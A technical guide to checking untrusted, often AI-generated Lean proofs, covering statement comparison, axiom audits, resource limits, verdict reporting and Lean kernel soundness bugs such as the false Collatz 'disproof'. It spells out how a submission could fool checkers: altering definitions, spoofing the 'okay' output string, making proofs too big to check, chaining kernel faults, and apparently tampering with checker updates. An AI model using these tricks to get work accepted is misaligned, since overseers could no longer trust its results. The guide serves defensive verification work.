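In Lean, comparing the assumed formula isn't enough, because its meaning depends on definitions. Take this challenge file:

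```lean
def limit : Nat := 100
def Big (n : Nat) : Prop := limit < n
theorem target : Big 50 := sorry
```

The theorem is false, since 100 is not less than 50. A submission can prove it by changing the first line to `limit : Nat := 10`. The statement is still `Big 50`, and `Big` is still defined as `limit < n`, so a checker that compares only the statement and the definition of `Big` finds no difference.

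It also has to look up the definitions of the names in the statement, then the definitions of the names in those, and so on until it finds no new names. Here the search leads from `Big` to `limit`, where the files differ. It also leads to the natural numbers, the "less than" sign and the rest of Lean's basic library. Definitions that only the proof uses may differ, because they don't affect what the theorem claims.

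According to Reservoir, `comparator` also always compares the declarations in Lean's basic library that have a special meaning for the kernel, even if the statement doesn't mention them. For example, the kernel computes operations on natural numbers with fast built-in arithmetic instead of unfolding their definitions, so a submission could define its own `Nat.add` that disagrees with that arithmetic.

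The comparison does not detect a mistake that affects both files in the same way. In an account of verifying software with Lean, the Ethereum Foundation notes that a bug in the elaborator can lead the kernel to verify an unintended statement. If the bug affects the challenge and the solution alike, the two core-language terms will match. The preflight has to catch this, for example by having someone read the complete printed type.

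### The axiom audit

Replay adds any well-formed axiom to the environment, so the audit has to find the ones that the target depends on. It uses the same kind of search as the comparison of definitions, but follows proofs too. It starts from the target theorem, collects every name in its statement and proof, and then does the same for each of those names. Suppose the target cites lemma A, lemma A cites lemma B, and lemma B is unfinished. The search goes from the target to A, then to B, then to `sorryAx`, which is not in the permitted set.

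The permitted set can include more than the usual three axioms. Keel's theorems about the checker itself need only those three, but the results that connect the checker to a formal model of C use two more, which the model includes for external functions and inline assembly. Someone rechecking Keel should permit those two by name and read what they assert.

According to Reservoir, SafeVerify applies the audit to all the definitions and theorems in the submitted file, while `comparator` applies it only to the theorems listed in its configuration. If a submission contains an abandoned lemma that still uses `sorry` but that nothing else cites, then by these descriptions SafeVerify would reject the submission and `comparator` would not. The rejection would inconvenience the prover, even though the unused lemma doesn't affect the proof of the target.

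Unlike SafeVerify, `comparator` compares the statements and audits the axioms before the replay. This order is safe because `comparator` reads the exported text in its own process, where the submission can't alter the audit, and accepts the submission only if the replay also succeeds.

Replay used to fail on proofs by native evaluation. In a report shown on LeanParanoia's Reservoir page, the kernel couldn't find a function that the calculation needed. Replay now accepts the axioms of these proofs, so the audit has become more important for them.

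### Three Lean checkers compared

Many people who set up their own checks don't know these tools exist. In *zero-trust AI benchmark*, Hatfield (2026) described the pipeline of banned words and axiom lists mentioned earlier. The first reply about checking recommended `comparator`, and James Hanson added that `lean4checker` is "really only good for catching basic environment hacking". Hatfield agreed that the name "zero-trust" wasn't justified and planned to add `comparator`.

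However, `comparator` wouldn't have changed the benchmark's one success, in which Gemini 3 Flash had apparently solved an open problem, Green's Problem 24, in 178 seconds. Another participant pointed out that the formal statement was a trivial upper bound, already known in the literature, that someone had mislabeled as open research. The proof matched its statement, so none of the three tools would have rejected it.

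According to a notice titled *Deprecated* on `lean4checker`'s old page, Lean has included the tool as `leanchecker` since version 4.28.0, so it no longer needs a separate installation. By default, it starts from the environment provided by a module's imports and replays only that module. With the `--fresh` option, it also replays the imported declarations, on a single thread and possibly much more slowly. It uses Lean's own kernel, so the notice doesn't describe it as an external verifier.

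SafeVerify takes two compiled files, a target and a submission, and replays the contents of both but not their imports. If a submission imports a helper file that the prover also wrote, an unchecked declaration in the helper file counts as proved, and the axiom audit won't reveal it. Whoever runs the check can prevent this by requiring a single file that imports only trusted libraries, or by changing the script to replay the imports, as SafeVerify's instructions suggest.

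SafeVerify requires the definitions in the two files to match unless the target's version depends on `sorry`, which leaves another gap. In the example above, suppose the author had written `def limit : Nat := sorry` so that the prover could choose the number. `Big` uses `limit`, so it depends on `sorry` too, and the submission may replace its body with `True`, which makes `Big 50` trivially true. `comparator` avoids this by having the author name the definitions that a submission may fill in.

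| | `lean4checker --fresh` | SafeVerify | `comparator` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Compiled module | Compiled target and compiled submission | Challenge and solution as source files, with a list of theorems and permitted axioms |
| What it replays | The module and everything it imports | The contents of both files | The exported solution, including library declarations |
| Statement comparison | None | Name, kind and type of each declaration in the target, and the bodies of finished definitions | The statement and every declaration it uses, directly or indirectly |
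| Axiom audit | None | All definitions and theorems in the submission | The listed theorems |
| Treatment of imports | Replays them | Assumes they are correct | Replays them, and compares those the statement uses |
| Known gaps | Malformed compiled files, added axioms, changed statements | Malformed compiled files, unchecked declarations in imports, changes to definitions that depend on unfinished ones | Mistakes in the challenge file, faults in the sandbox, the tool or the kernel |

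For a new proof from an untrusted system, `comparator` is the best of the three. `lean4checker` suits people who want to catch accidents in their own project, and the Lean Language Reference recommends running it automatically whenever a project changes. SafeVerify remains useful for older results because its developer keeps versions for the Lean releases that DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Kimina-Prover and Seed-Prover used, so people can recheck those teams' published proofs. PutnamBench, a benchmark of competition problems, has used SafeVerify to verify some of the solutions on its leaderboard.

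### Valid proofs that the comparison refuses

The `match` expression is a common reason why identical text elaborates to different terms, which makes an exact comparison reject a valid proof. A `match` chooses a result according to the form of its input, and Lean compiles it into a helper function whose name or arguments may differ from one occurrence to another.

In *applying theorem statements that contain "match"* (Nelson, 2024), a user tried to apply a theorem with a `match` in its statement to a special case. Lean reported a type mismatch, although the "expected" and "found" types in the error message read the same. *Different behaviour in `example` and `TermElabM`* (Aniva, 2026) describes a related case in which a one-line proof failed when Lean processed it in the ordinary way but worked when a metaprogram processed it, although the two goals looked identical.

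SafeVerify can print the expected and actual types when a comparison fails, but that is little help if they look the same. Nelson solved this by moving the `match` into a definition and using that definition in both places. A challenge author can do the same by putting the definition in a trusted file that both the challenge and the submission import, so that both statements refer to the same function.

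AXLE's *verify proof*, the documentation of another Lean checker, describes a more lenient option that compares types after kernel reduction, which unfolds definitions and carries out computations. Two helper functions with different names may then reduce to the same term. This is sound in principle, because Lean already treats types that reduce to the same term as equal. It would also expose the altered `limit`, since `Big 50` reduces to a statement about 100 in one file and about 10 in the other. But some names, such as those of newly declared data types, don't unfold. A submission could declare a different data type under the same name, so the checker still has to compare those declarations separately.

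The comparison is unnecessary if the prover never writes the statement, as in the equational competition, where the judge program writes the goal. Ma and colleagues note that a solver that reconstructed the goal might order the variables or parse the equation differently. When the judge supplies the goal, the kernel's ordinary type check does the comparison and accepts any term whose type reduces to the same thing as the goal. LeanEval's "bridge" file works similarly.

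Some wrongful refusals will remain, but they are much less serious than wrongful acceptances. In a discussion with GasStationManager in May 2025, Jason Rute wanted a checker with no false positives but thought a few false negatives were fine. He argued that if the tool accepted a theorem whose type didn't match the reference, people should treat it as seriously as a kernel bug. This seems the right priority, particularly because a prover whose submission is refused can usually keep its proof and change only how it restates the theorem.

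## Setting resource limits and reporting the verdict

During a replay, the kernel may crash, run out of memory or still be working after an hour, leaving the checking party with neither an accepted proof nor an identified fault. The checking party therefore has to decide beforehand how much time and memory a submission may use, and what to report if the check stops early.

### Short proofs that take hours to check

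A number is powerful if every prime that divides it does so at least twice. For example, 8 = 2³ and 9 = 3² are powerful, but 10 = 2 × 5 is not. Paul Erdős, and later Mollin and Walsh, conjectured that three consecutive numbers are never all powerful. The conjecture is still open, but *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős–Mollin–Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (Mian and Siddique, 2026) proves in Lean that no such triple exists below 10¹⁴.

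Part of their proof is ordinary reasoning. In such a triple, the first number must be odd. Otherwise the first or the third would be divisible by 2 but not by 4, and so would not be powerful. So it is enough to list the odd powerful numbers, find the pairs that differ by 2, and show that the number between each pair is not powerful. The smallest pair is 25 and 27, and 26 = 2 × 13 is not powerful. Only seven such pairs exist below 10¹⁴, but finding them takes a long calculation. Mian and Siddique wanted the kernel to do all of it, without native evaluation.

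A single use of `decide` covers the numbers up to 10⁸ in 12.6 seconds. With the bound raised to 10⁹, the check never finished, even though the proof does not get longer and the larger range contains only about three times as many odd powerful numbers. The kernel keeps the whole calculation in memory, and memory use grew past 1.7 GB until the machine made no more progress.

Mian and Siddique therefore divided the range into intervals and checked each in its own process, so that the memory was free again afterwards. With shortened names, the first certificate is:

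```lean
theorem chunk_0000 :
    checkChunkT 1 10310522 2500 bTable [25, 70225] = true := by
  decide +kernel
```

One certificate states that the list of odd powerful numbers from 1 to 10,310,522 has 2,500 entries, and that the pairs differing by 2 start at 25 and 70,225. The kernel has to produce the list to check this. The theorem for 10¹⁴ needed 3,204 such certificates, and an earlier theorem for 10¹² needed 320. The two sets together took about 46 hours of processor time, and no process used more than 7.9 GB of memory.

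A certificate's length is a poor predictor of its checking time. Of the 320 certificates, the first took 3.8 seconds to check and the last took between 242 and 305 seconds. Both list about 2,500 numbers, but those in the last are larger, and the kernel works more slowly with larger numbers.

How the prover arranges the calculation can matter more. Every odd powerful number has the form a²b³ with b squarefree, and each of the 320 certificates recomputed the possible values of b. Putting these values in a shared table, `bTable` above, reduced the total time from 57,652 seconds to 2,422. With a limit of 120 seconds per certificate, some of the original 320 would have failed to finish. All 3,204 later ones would have passed, since none took more than 61 seconds. Strict limits are easier to justify when the prover can rearrange a proof like this.

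### What each limit guards against

A time limit stops calculations that would run for hours or never end. Ma and colleagues had to allow for this in the equational competition, where even a short counterexample can take a long time to check. The rule "take the remainder of 3x + 5y on division by 100" defines an operation in one line, but confirming that it always satisfies an equation with four variables can require checking 100⁴, or 100 million, cases. Their solver counts the cases in advance and discards any counterexample that would exceed the judge's limit.

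Memory limits protect the other checks on the same machine and can also block some attacks. The reference-counter fault that OpenAI's models found in Lean needed at least 18 GB of free memory, so a 16 GB limit on the process would probably have prevented it.

A limit on recursion depth keeps deeply nested terms from crashing the kernel. The kernel checks such a term by calling itself on the parts, then on their parts, and each unfinished call takes up space in a region of memory called the stack. Without a limit, a term that is nested too deeply can overflow the stack.

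The checking party should limit the size of the certificate for the same reasons it limits the size of the formula, and should again measure the size after expansion. This test takes little computation and protects the program reading the file, but the certificates above would pass it easily.

Limiting the number of attempts keeps one prover from using all the machine time and reduces the chance that a bad proof passes because of a fault in the checker. In the control-engineering framework described earlier, Cao and colleagues allowed at most five proposed functions per system. For each safety condition, they allowed 30 seconds per SMT solver query and up to six rounds of Lean proof repair within 900 seconds. Five functions with four conditions each could take 5 × 4 × 900 = 18,000 seconds, or five hours, in Lean alone, so the framework also stops after 2,400 seconds on any one system.

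Their experiments suggest that such limits often have little effect on the results. Of 81 systems that the framework had verified, SMT solvers alone could confirm 58 with 30 seconds per condition and only one more with 900 seconds. In another test, the model tried to repair 26 failed Lean proofs. It repaired 21 when it received organized error messages, using about two rounds per proof on average, but only one when it was told only that the proof had failed. A low limit on attempts therefore seems reasonable if the prover gets useful error messages.

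### Limits outside and inside the checker

The operating system can stop a checker that runs too long or uses too much memory. This works even if the checker is stuck, but the result then depends on the machine and what else is running on it.

Xin, Schneidman and colleagues (2026), in *AXLE*, measured this effect on AXLE, Axiom Math's online service for checking Lean code. On a machine with eight processors, the median request took 1.05 seconds when eight ran at once and 4.68 seconds when 16 did. A proof that finishes just within the time limit on a quiet machine could therefore time out on a busy one. The service's documentation, Axiom Math's *AXLE*, nevertheless calls timeouts deterministic ("the same input yields the same outcome"), and the service never retries them. This held in the test, where the numbers of passes, failures and timeouts among 5,000 proofs were the same at every load.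 But nine in ten requests finished within 12 seconds even on the busy machine, far below the 150-second limit, so the test included few borderline cases.

A limit inside the checker can count steps instead of seconds. Checking a proof with the same settings then stops at the same point on a fast or slow machine and gives the same verdict. Lean's elaborator, for example, measures its work in "heartbeats", which count memory allocations.

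Until August 2026, Lean's kernel limited recursion depth only by stopping when the physical stack was nearly full. Suppose the stack holds 8 million bytes. A build of Lean that uses 500 bytes per call can go 16,000 levels deep, while one that uses 800 bytes stops at 10,000. A proof that needs 12,000 levels would pass in the first build and fail in the second, although the kernel's rules are the same. According to the release notes for Lean 4.33.0 (2026), the old limit varied with the platform, build and compiler optimization level, so people could not reproduce it reliably. The new limit depends only on the `maxRecDepth` option.

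This has a small drawback, because some deeply recursive code now needs a higher setting. One line in the source file can raise the limit, which is convenient for ordinary work but unsuitable for a check, where the submitter shouldn't choose the limits. The text export doesn't include this setting, so whoever runs the check has to set the depth for the replay. A valid proof that needed a higher limit during the build may need one again during the replay.

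A checker needs one limit inside the program and another outside it, because the inside limit has no effect while the program is running code that never checks it. Ma and colleagues' solver checks its deadline at convenient points, such as the end of a search round, and an outer timer stops any part that checks too rarely. Ideally, the inside limit is low enough to be reached first in ordinary cases, which keeps the verdict reproducible.

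### Budgeting for a thousand submissions

In August 2026, AXLE allowed each request 120 seconds by default and 900 seconds at most, with 16 GB of memory. An undated page of AXLE's documentation describes a separate service that runs `comparator`, also with a default time limit of 120 seconds. The service's memory limit is optional, and the page's example sets it to 4,096 MB. Axiom Math no longer lists this service among AXLE's tools.

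To plan for the worst case, the checking party multiplies the time limit by the number of submissions. At 120 seconds each, 1,000 submissions need up to 33.3 hours of machine time. Running eight at once reduces the wait to a little over four hours if the machine has enough processors and memory. With a 900-second limit, the total machine time could reach 250 hours.

Xin and colleagues ran `comparator` on 1,000 real requests to AXLE with a limit of 600 seconds. The checks took about 42 hours of machine time in total. The median check took 95.7 seconds, so a limit of 120 seconds would have left little margin above the median on that machine. Sixty-two requests reached the 600-second limit without a verdict and used about a quarter of the total time.

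Some of those 62 might have been valid proofs, and refusing valid long proofs is the main drawback of a time limit. We can estimate how many were valid using AXLE's own checker, `verify_proof`. It is much faster because it doesn't replay the environment, and it reached a verdict on all 1,000 requests. It accepted 58 of the 938 that `comparator` finished, and `comparator` agreed every time. A comparison with SafeVerify on the same requests shows that `verify_proof` accepted either 58 or 59 in total, so it accepted at most one of the 62.

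The loss was small because most of these requests contained failed proofs, but it would be larger for finished research. Mian and Siddique's theorem for 10¹⁴ takes about 30 hours of processor time to check, far beyond any limit that AXLE offers. Anyone who wants to accept such proofs has to arrange a higher time limit for each one.

For everyday submissions, a fast check can come first. In this sample, `verify_proof` took about 2.6 hours for all 1,000 requests. Running `comparator` on the proofs that passed, at most 59, would add no more than two hours at 120 seconds each, or less than ten hours at 600 seconds each. The fast check can miss an unchecked declaration, but `comparator` would still examine every proof that the fast check accepts. The fast check could also reject a valid proof, which would then get no second check, but in this sample it rejected nothing that either of the stricter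 tools accepted.

### Accepted, rejected or unresolved

A check that can stop early needs three verdicts. "Accepted" should mean that every step succeeded, and "rejected" that the checker found a specific fault in the submission. "Unresolved" should cover everything else, including every crash and timeout.

| What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The kernel accepts every declaration, the statement matches and the target uses only permitted axioms | Accepted |
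| The kernel finds that a proof has the wrong type | Rejected |
| The theorem or one of its definitions differs from the original | Rejected |
| The theorem depends on an axiom outside the permitted set | Rejected |
| The check reaches a limit on time, memory or depth | Unresolved |
| The checker crashes, or the exporter doesn't match the version of Lean | Unresolved |
| The process ends normally but doesn't name the theorem as accepted | Unresolved |

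Rejecting a proof doesn't refute the theorem, which may have another proof. A timeout is even less informative. In Cao and colleagues' running example, Lean proved a condition on which an SMT solver had timed out. Their framework left 24 of its 105 systems unresolved, and other tools had verified two of those, though under their own conditions, which were sometimes looser. Similarly, when a search stage in Ma and colleagues' solver runs out of time, it returns "no candidate", and failing to find a counterexample doesn't count as evidence that the implication holds.

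The third verdict is useful because rejected and unresolved proofs require different people to act. The author has to change a rejected proof, while an unresolved one may need only a higher limit or a repaired tool. Jason Gross's small file, which `comparator` refused by accident, is an unresolved case. A program that decides whether to add a theorem to a library should still block both kinds, since neither proof can be relied on. Since July 2026, AXLE has separated some of these cases by giving timeouts and memory failures their own error types. It previously reported both as general runtime errors.

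A crash needs more attention than a timeout because the input may have triggered a fault in the checker. Whoever runs the checker should keep the input file and find the cause. If they instead rerun the check until the proof passes, an attacker gets as many tries as needed.

If rejections count against a prover but unresolved results do not, the prover can avoid the penalty for a bad proof by making it too large to check. An unresolved submission should therefore earn no credit and use up one of the permitted attempts. Published benchmark results should also include the number of unresolved submissions, so that readers can judge whether the limits were too strict.

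### False reports of success

Even when a checker's verdicts are right, the program that reports them can turn a failure into a success. Mian and Siddique describe such a case in their record of their project's errors. Lean read a comment in a way that separated an option from the theorem it was meant for. The check of the shared table then stopped at the default heartbeat limit, and the script that ran the checks filtered its log in a way that made this failure look like a success.

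That check mattered because if the table lacked one value of b, the search would silently skip every number built from it. Lean could not have completed the final theorem without the check, so the false report could mislead the people running the project but not produce the theorem. Mian and Siddique found and fixed the error. A project that treated its log as the final result would have unintentionally published a false claim of success.

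AXLE's `comparator` page describes a similar weak point. The service sets the `okay` field to true if the tool's output contains "Your solution is okay!". That output also includes messages from building the submission. If these include text that the submitted code prints, a submission could print the phrase itself. The response also contains the process's exit status and the names of the validated theorems, and users should at least check those too. It would be safer for the checker to write its verdict somewhere the submission can't reach.

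People can also misread a correct report. In AXLE's basic `check` tool, `okay` means only that the code compiles. A proof that uses `sorry` still gets `okay: true`, with the theorem's name in a separate list of failed declarations. In `verify_proof`, the same unfinished proof gets `okay: false`. A script that reads `okay` from `check` instead of `verify_proof` will count unfinished proofs as successes.

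*StatClaim* (Manathunga, 2026) presents a system with stronger protection against such mistakes. StatClaim is a language for describing the design of a study, such as a medical trial, before anyone collects data. A researcher can state, for example, that two groups will have 50 participants each and that a certain test will wrongly report a difference at most 5% of the time. StatClaim turns the claim into a Lean theorem, generates a proof and issues a certificate if all its checks succeed.

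Before the check, StatClaim confirms that Lean and its libraries are the expected versions. Afterwards, it confirms that no files changed during the run, audits the axioms of every required theorem, and looks for a completion marker that includes a hash of the study's inputs. If the researcher changes the error limit from 5% to 1%, the hash changes too, so StatClaim won't accept the log of an earlier run for the new one. If a run ends early, the marker is missing, and StatClaim reports the claim as unresolved even if the exit status is normal.

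The marker works well here because StatClaim writes the proof itself. An untrusted prover that knew the inputs could calculate the hash and print the marker without proving anything. For outside submissions, the marker should come from the checking process and contain a random number that the submitted code cannot access.

### What to record

Other people can repeat a check only if they know exactly what was checked and how. A useful record contains:

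- the original formula, with a hash that covers its definitions
- a hash of the submission and of the exported certificate
- the exact versions of Lean, the libraries, the exporter and every checker
- the permitted axioms, and the axioms that the proof uses
- each limit, with the time and memory that the check needed
- the type of machine, and how many checks ran at once
- the verdict and its reason, the name of the theorem, the exit status and the unfiltered log
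- the number and verdicts of earlier attempts at the same formula
- the command that repeats the check

Several of the projects keep much of this. Ma and colleagues list hashes that connect their solver, the judge version and the results file behind each reported figure. AXLE's responses identify the exact version of the software that handled the request. Mian and Siddique left two small mistakes in the comments of their Lean files because the corrected files would no longer have matched the recorded checks.

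Recording the version matters most when someone finds a fault in the checker. In August 2026, AXLE withdrew Lean 4.32.0 because of a kernel error and replaced it with 4.32.2. Its developers noted that all earlier versions had the same error. Anyone who had recorded the version with each verdict could list the proofs to check again.

A hash shows that a file has changed, but not who made it. StatClaim's certificates carry no digital signature, as Manathunga points out, so someone could replace a certificate and its hashes together. The command that rechecks a certificate therefore regenerates the expected theorem and reruns the proof and the axiom audit, rather than relying on the old log.

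Repeating a check can take a lot of computing time even when the original run is perfectly recorded. Mian and Siddique's automatic tests recheck the general lemmas after every change but leave out the 3,524 certificates, which would exceed the free computing allowance. Readers who don't want to use 46 hours of processor time have to trust the published logs or check a sample. Rechecking 32 of the 3,204 certificates for 10¹⁴ would take about 18 minutes at the average speed. This would probably expose an entirely invented log, but if only one certificate were false, a random sample of 32 would have about a 1% chance of including it.

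## Errors in the kernel and the use of a second one

Confined builds, limits and careful records depend on the kernel checking proofs correctly. In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted a false proof about a famous conjecture, and one version of a second kernel accepted it too.

### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is about a procedure that starts with a positive whole number and repeatedly halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. According to the conjecture, every starting number eventually reaches 1, but nobody has proved or refuted this.

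On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof, with no `sorry`, that the conjecture is false. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of `False` and reported the fault. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian's post on the forum Tildes, quotes Leonardo de Moura's postmortem at length. According to the postmortem, the Lean developers pushed a fix one hour after the report and merged it after Joachim Breitner had reviewed it. The corrected version, Lean 4.32.2, is also dated 28 July.

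The fault concerned inductive types, which are data types that an author declares by listing the ways to build their members. A harmless example shows which check was missing:

```lean
structure Tagged (tag : Nat) (α : Type) where
  value : α

inductive Chain where
  | stop : Chain
  | next : Tagged 5 Chain → Chain
```

`Tagged` wraps a value of some type α, and its own type includes a number, the tag. A `Chain` is either `stop` or another chain wrapped with the tag 5. `Chain` is a nested inductive type because its declaration uses `Chain` inside another inductive type, `Tagged`.

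To process a nested type, the kernel generates an auxiliary type, here a copy of `Tagged` made for this one use. The copy has a single field, of type `Chain`. The number 5 disappears because no field of `Tagged` mentions the tag. Lean's developers call a parameter like the tag a phantom parameter.

The kernel checked the auxiliary type but not the arguments that had disappeared. Someone could therefore have replaced the 5 with `true`, even though a tag must be a number. Lean's front end checks these arguments, so ordinary source text couldn't trigger the fault, but a metaprogram could by sending the declaration straight to the kernel. Once the kernel had accepted an ill-typed term, it could be made to accept a proof of `False`, from which the negation of the Collatz conjecture follows. The fix makes the kernel check the missing arguments. De Moura calls the fault an implementation bug because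 Lean's written rules already required those arguments to have the right type.

Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the fault could get a false proof past `comparator` too. The metaprogram runs only during the sandboxed build, but the bad declaration leaves the sandbox as ordinary data, and the official kernel makes the same error again during the replay. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844*, a record of the fault in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities, rates its severity at 6.8 out of 10 and lists every version before 4.32.2 as affected.

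Kumar's proof also passed a second kernel, a week-old version of nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did check phantom arguments and should have caught the proof, but the old version had an unrelated fault. In Lean's core language, a projection is a term that picks one field out of a structure and records the name of the structure's type. The old nanoda did not verify that name. Jeremy Chen had reported the problem, and it was fixed in nanoda a week before Gopinathan reported the fault in Lean. In the Collatz proof, the old nanoda examined the expression that Lean's kernel had skipped, but wrongly accepted it.

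Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but he couldn't rule out that his model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find such faults had recently become available.

Lean4lean, a kernel that Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean, had the same fault as the official kernel because it ports the official kernel's treatment of inductive types. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, a page on a public test site for Lean kernels, warns that lean4lean is "not really an independent implementation".

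De Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the proof needed two distinct bugs to pass both kernels, but that users need current versions of both. Nanoda would have rejected the proof for anyone who had updated it during the previous week, but for other users both kernels would have accepted it.

### Other faults that AI helped to find

The fault that Patrick Hulin found using GPT-5.6 Sol was also a missing check, and Lean 4.32.1 fixed it. The kernel rejected free variables (names that nothing in the term introduces) in the bodies of definitions and theorems, but not in opaque declarations, whose bodies later proofs cannot unfold. Exploiting this required hostile code in the same process as the kernel, so `comparator` users were safe.

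The two discoveries led to a wider review. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists 12 changes to the kernel and says how each affects people who use `comparator`:

- Two fixed faults that could get a false proof past `comparator` if the user ran no other kernel. One was the phantom-parameter fault. The other concerned universe levels, which sort Lean's types into a hierarchy with propositions at the bottom. The kernel did not always recognize that a level containing variables could turn out to be the level of propositions.
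- Four fixed actual or possible soundness faults that did not affect `comparator` users. They included Hulin's fault, a fault in the module system, and names that could clash with the ones the kernel generates for its auxiliary types.
- Six fixed no known way to prove `False`. Most of them make the kernel check its own assumptions more often.

Eleven days later, *Lean 4.33.1* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) announced fixes for the three faults that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported using the company's internal models. One was the overflowing reference counter described earlier, and the other two were in the kernel's logic.

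The first of these involved equality. The kernel often has to decide whether two terms are equal by computation. Its test never accepts unequal terms but sometimes fails to recognize equal ones. To save time, the kernel grouped terms it had already found equal. If it had matched a with b and b with c, it treated a and c as equal, even if the test would have failed on them directly.

Treating a and c as equal was correct, but the kernel's equality test could return "no" for a pair of terms early in a check and "yes" for the same pair later. OpenAI's input exploited this inconsistency while the kernel was generating a recursor, the function that carries out recursion and induction for a data type. The recursor's type no longer matched the way it computed, which allowed a proof of `False`. An OpenAI agent produced two different exploits, and nanoda rejected both. The kernel now stores only the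 exact pairs it has tested, so earlier tests no longer affect the answer.

The other fault was in how the kernel distinguishes proofs from data. Lean treats all proofs of the same proposition as equal. "Some number is greater than 2" can be proved using 3 or using 4, so a function that extracted the number from a proof would return 3 for one proof and 4 for an equal one, and 3 = 4 would follow. The kernel therefore has to block such extractions, which means recognizing when a type is a proposition. The function that checks this, `is_prop`, returned "no" when it couldn't determine what kind of type it had, and the kernel then allowed the extraction. The kernel now rejects the term. The developers also had to correct a copy of the faulty test in another file.

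Nanoda accepted the false proof that used this fault, but the developers believe lean4lean would have rejected it. The Collatz case was the opposite, because lean4lean had the kernel's fault and nanoda did not. The table gives the same information for five faults that could have misled someone checking an untrusted proof.

| Fault in the official kernel or its runtime | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
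| Unchecked phantom arguments | Did not share it, but an older version had a separate fault that the same proof exploited | Shared it |
| Level of propositions not recognized | Protects users, according to the release notes | Not reported |
| Equality answers that depended on earlier questions | Rejected both exploits | Not reported |
| Type wrongly treated as data | Shared it | Probably did not share it |
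| Overflowing reference counter | Unaffected | Probably exposed, because it runs on Lean's runtime |

Some of the remaining changes add a second check inside the same kernel. For example, The Lean Language Reference says that the kernel previously installed its generated recursors unchecked. It now checks that each one has a valid type and that computing with it never changes the type of the result. The new check rejects nothing that was well formed, but it might catch a future bug in the code that generates recursors. Lean also requires a newer version of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, because bugs in older versions could make Lean's results wrong in rare cases. A kernel that doesn't use GMP would catch those errors.

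### When two kernels make the same mistake

*Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, gives the usual argument for several kernels, that a bug in one version is "unlikely to be present in another". Nanoda shared one of the five faults in the table, which is much better than running the official kernel twice and repeating all five, but still a considerable overlap. Five faults are too few to give a reliable rate, particularly since people went looking for them.

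A little probability shows what the argument depends on. Let A be the event that the first kernel accepts a given invalid proof, and B the event that the second accepts it. The chance that both accept it is

P(A and B) = P(A) · P(B given A)

If each kernel accepts one invalid proof in a thousand and their errors are independent, both accept one in a million. But if the second kernel contains code copied from the first, including the fault, it may accept nearly every invalid proof that the first accepts, and so add almost no protection.

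Programmers can also make related mistakes without copying each other. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee explained in 1985 that this happens because some inputs are harder to handle than others. Suppose that 1% of invalid proofs use a difficult feature, such as nested inductive types, and that a newly written kernel has a 10% chance of wrongly accepting each of these and no chance of accepting the rest. Its overall error rate is 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. Two separately written kernels will both accept 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of invalid proofs, or one in 10,000. Multiplying their overall error rates would give one in a million, which is too low by a factor of 100, because an invalid proof that the first kernel accepts probably belongs to the difficult 1%, where the second is also weak.

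In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities worked from the same specification to write 27 versions of a program that decided, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor. Each version was right in more than 99% of a million tests, but several versions failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The result showed that engineers couldn't multiply error rates to estimate the reliability of N-version programming, a proposed method of running several versions and taking a vote.

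Lean's kernels can share errors for several reasons. Their authors can read the official kernel's code when a rule is unclear, and they all have to implement the same difficult features. Four of the fixes in Lean 4.33.0 and 4.33.1 concern nested inductive types, so these are a good place to start testing a new kernel.

The formula describes invalid proofs that arise by chance. Both kernels are public, however, so an adversary can test a proof on them before submitting it. The risk then depends on whether a proof exists that passes both kernels and whether the adversary can find it. The two faults behind the Collatz proof were unrelated, and an accidental proof would almost certainly never have triggered both. The proof passed both kernels because its construction combined the two faults.

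Even then, a second kernel makes forgery harder. The adversary has to find two faults that exist at the same time and exploit both in one proof. Updating the kernels promptly shortens the time available to do this. However, one commenter on Hacker News worried about a service that updates nanoda every day, because tampering with the checker's distribution might be easier for a model than finding a fault in the kernel. Checking the source and hash of each update reduces this risk.

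Running a second kernel takes little time. In January 2026, nanoda checked Mathlib almost twice as fast as the official kernel, which Bailey attributed to nanoda having only one job. However, a second kernel can reject valid proofs because it lacks a feature or its version is incompatible. If two kernels disagree, whoever is checking the proof should not accept it until they find out which kernel is wrong. The disagreement exposes a fault that would have gone unnoticed with only one kernel.

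### The Lean Kernel Arena

Breitner's Lean Kernel Arena looks for such disagreements systematically by running many kernels on the same valid and invalid proofs, and it publishes the results. Breitner (2026) explained in *Lean Kernel Arena* that the kernels receive exported proofs as text, so the tests don't cover the risks of building a submission. Rute wanted a wider version that would also test `comparator` and SafeVerify against altered statements and attacks on files, but Breitner preferred to keep the two problems separate.

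By February 2026, the site had five separate kernels. The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean were complete. Breitner had written a deliberately simple "mini" kernel that handles only part of Lean, and Julian Berman was developing a kernel in Python. A sequence of small tutorial tests lets the author of a new kernel add one feature at a time. Breitner offered a drink to anyone who could get a false proof past the mini kernel, because any flaw in it would reveal a missing test.

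Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* describes one of the invalid proofs. The recursor for natural numbers defines a function by giving its value at 0 and a rule for getting from n to n + 1. The test supplies a false rule, which always returns the value at 0. Under that rule, 2 + 1 would equal 2, because adding 1 would change nothing. But a kernel adds particular numbers with fast built-in arithmetic, which gives 3. A kernel that accepts the false rule therefore has two ways of adding that give different results, which makes it possible to prove `False`. Bailey's program, nanoda, accepted this proof until the program was corrected. In the published results, nanoda and the official kernel now reject the proof, while lean4lean declines the test, giving no verdict.

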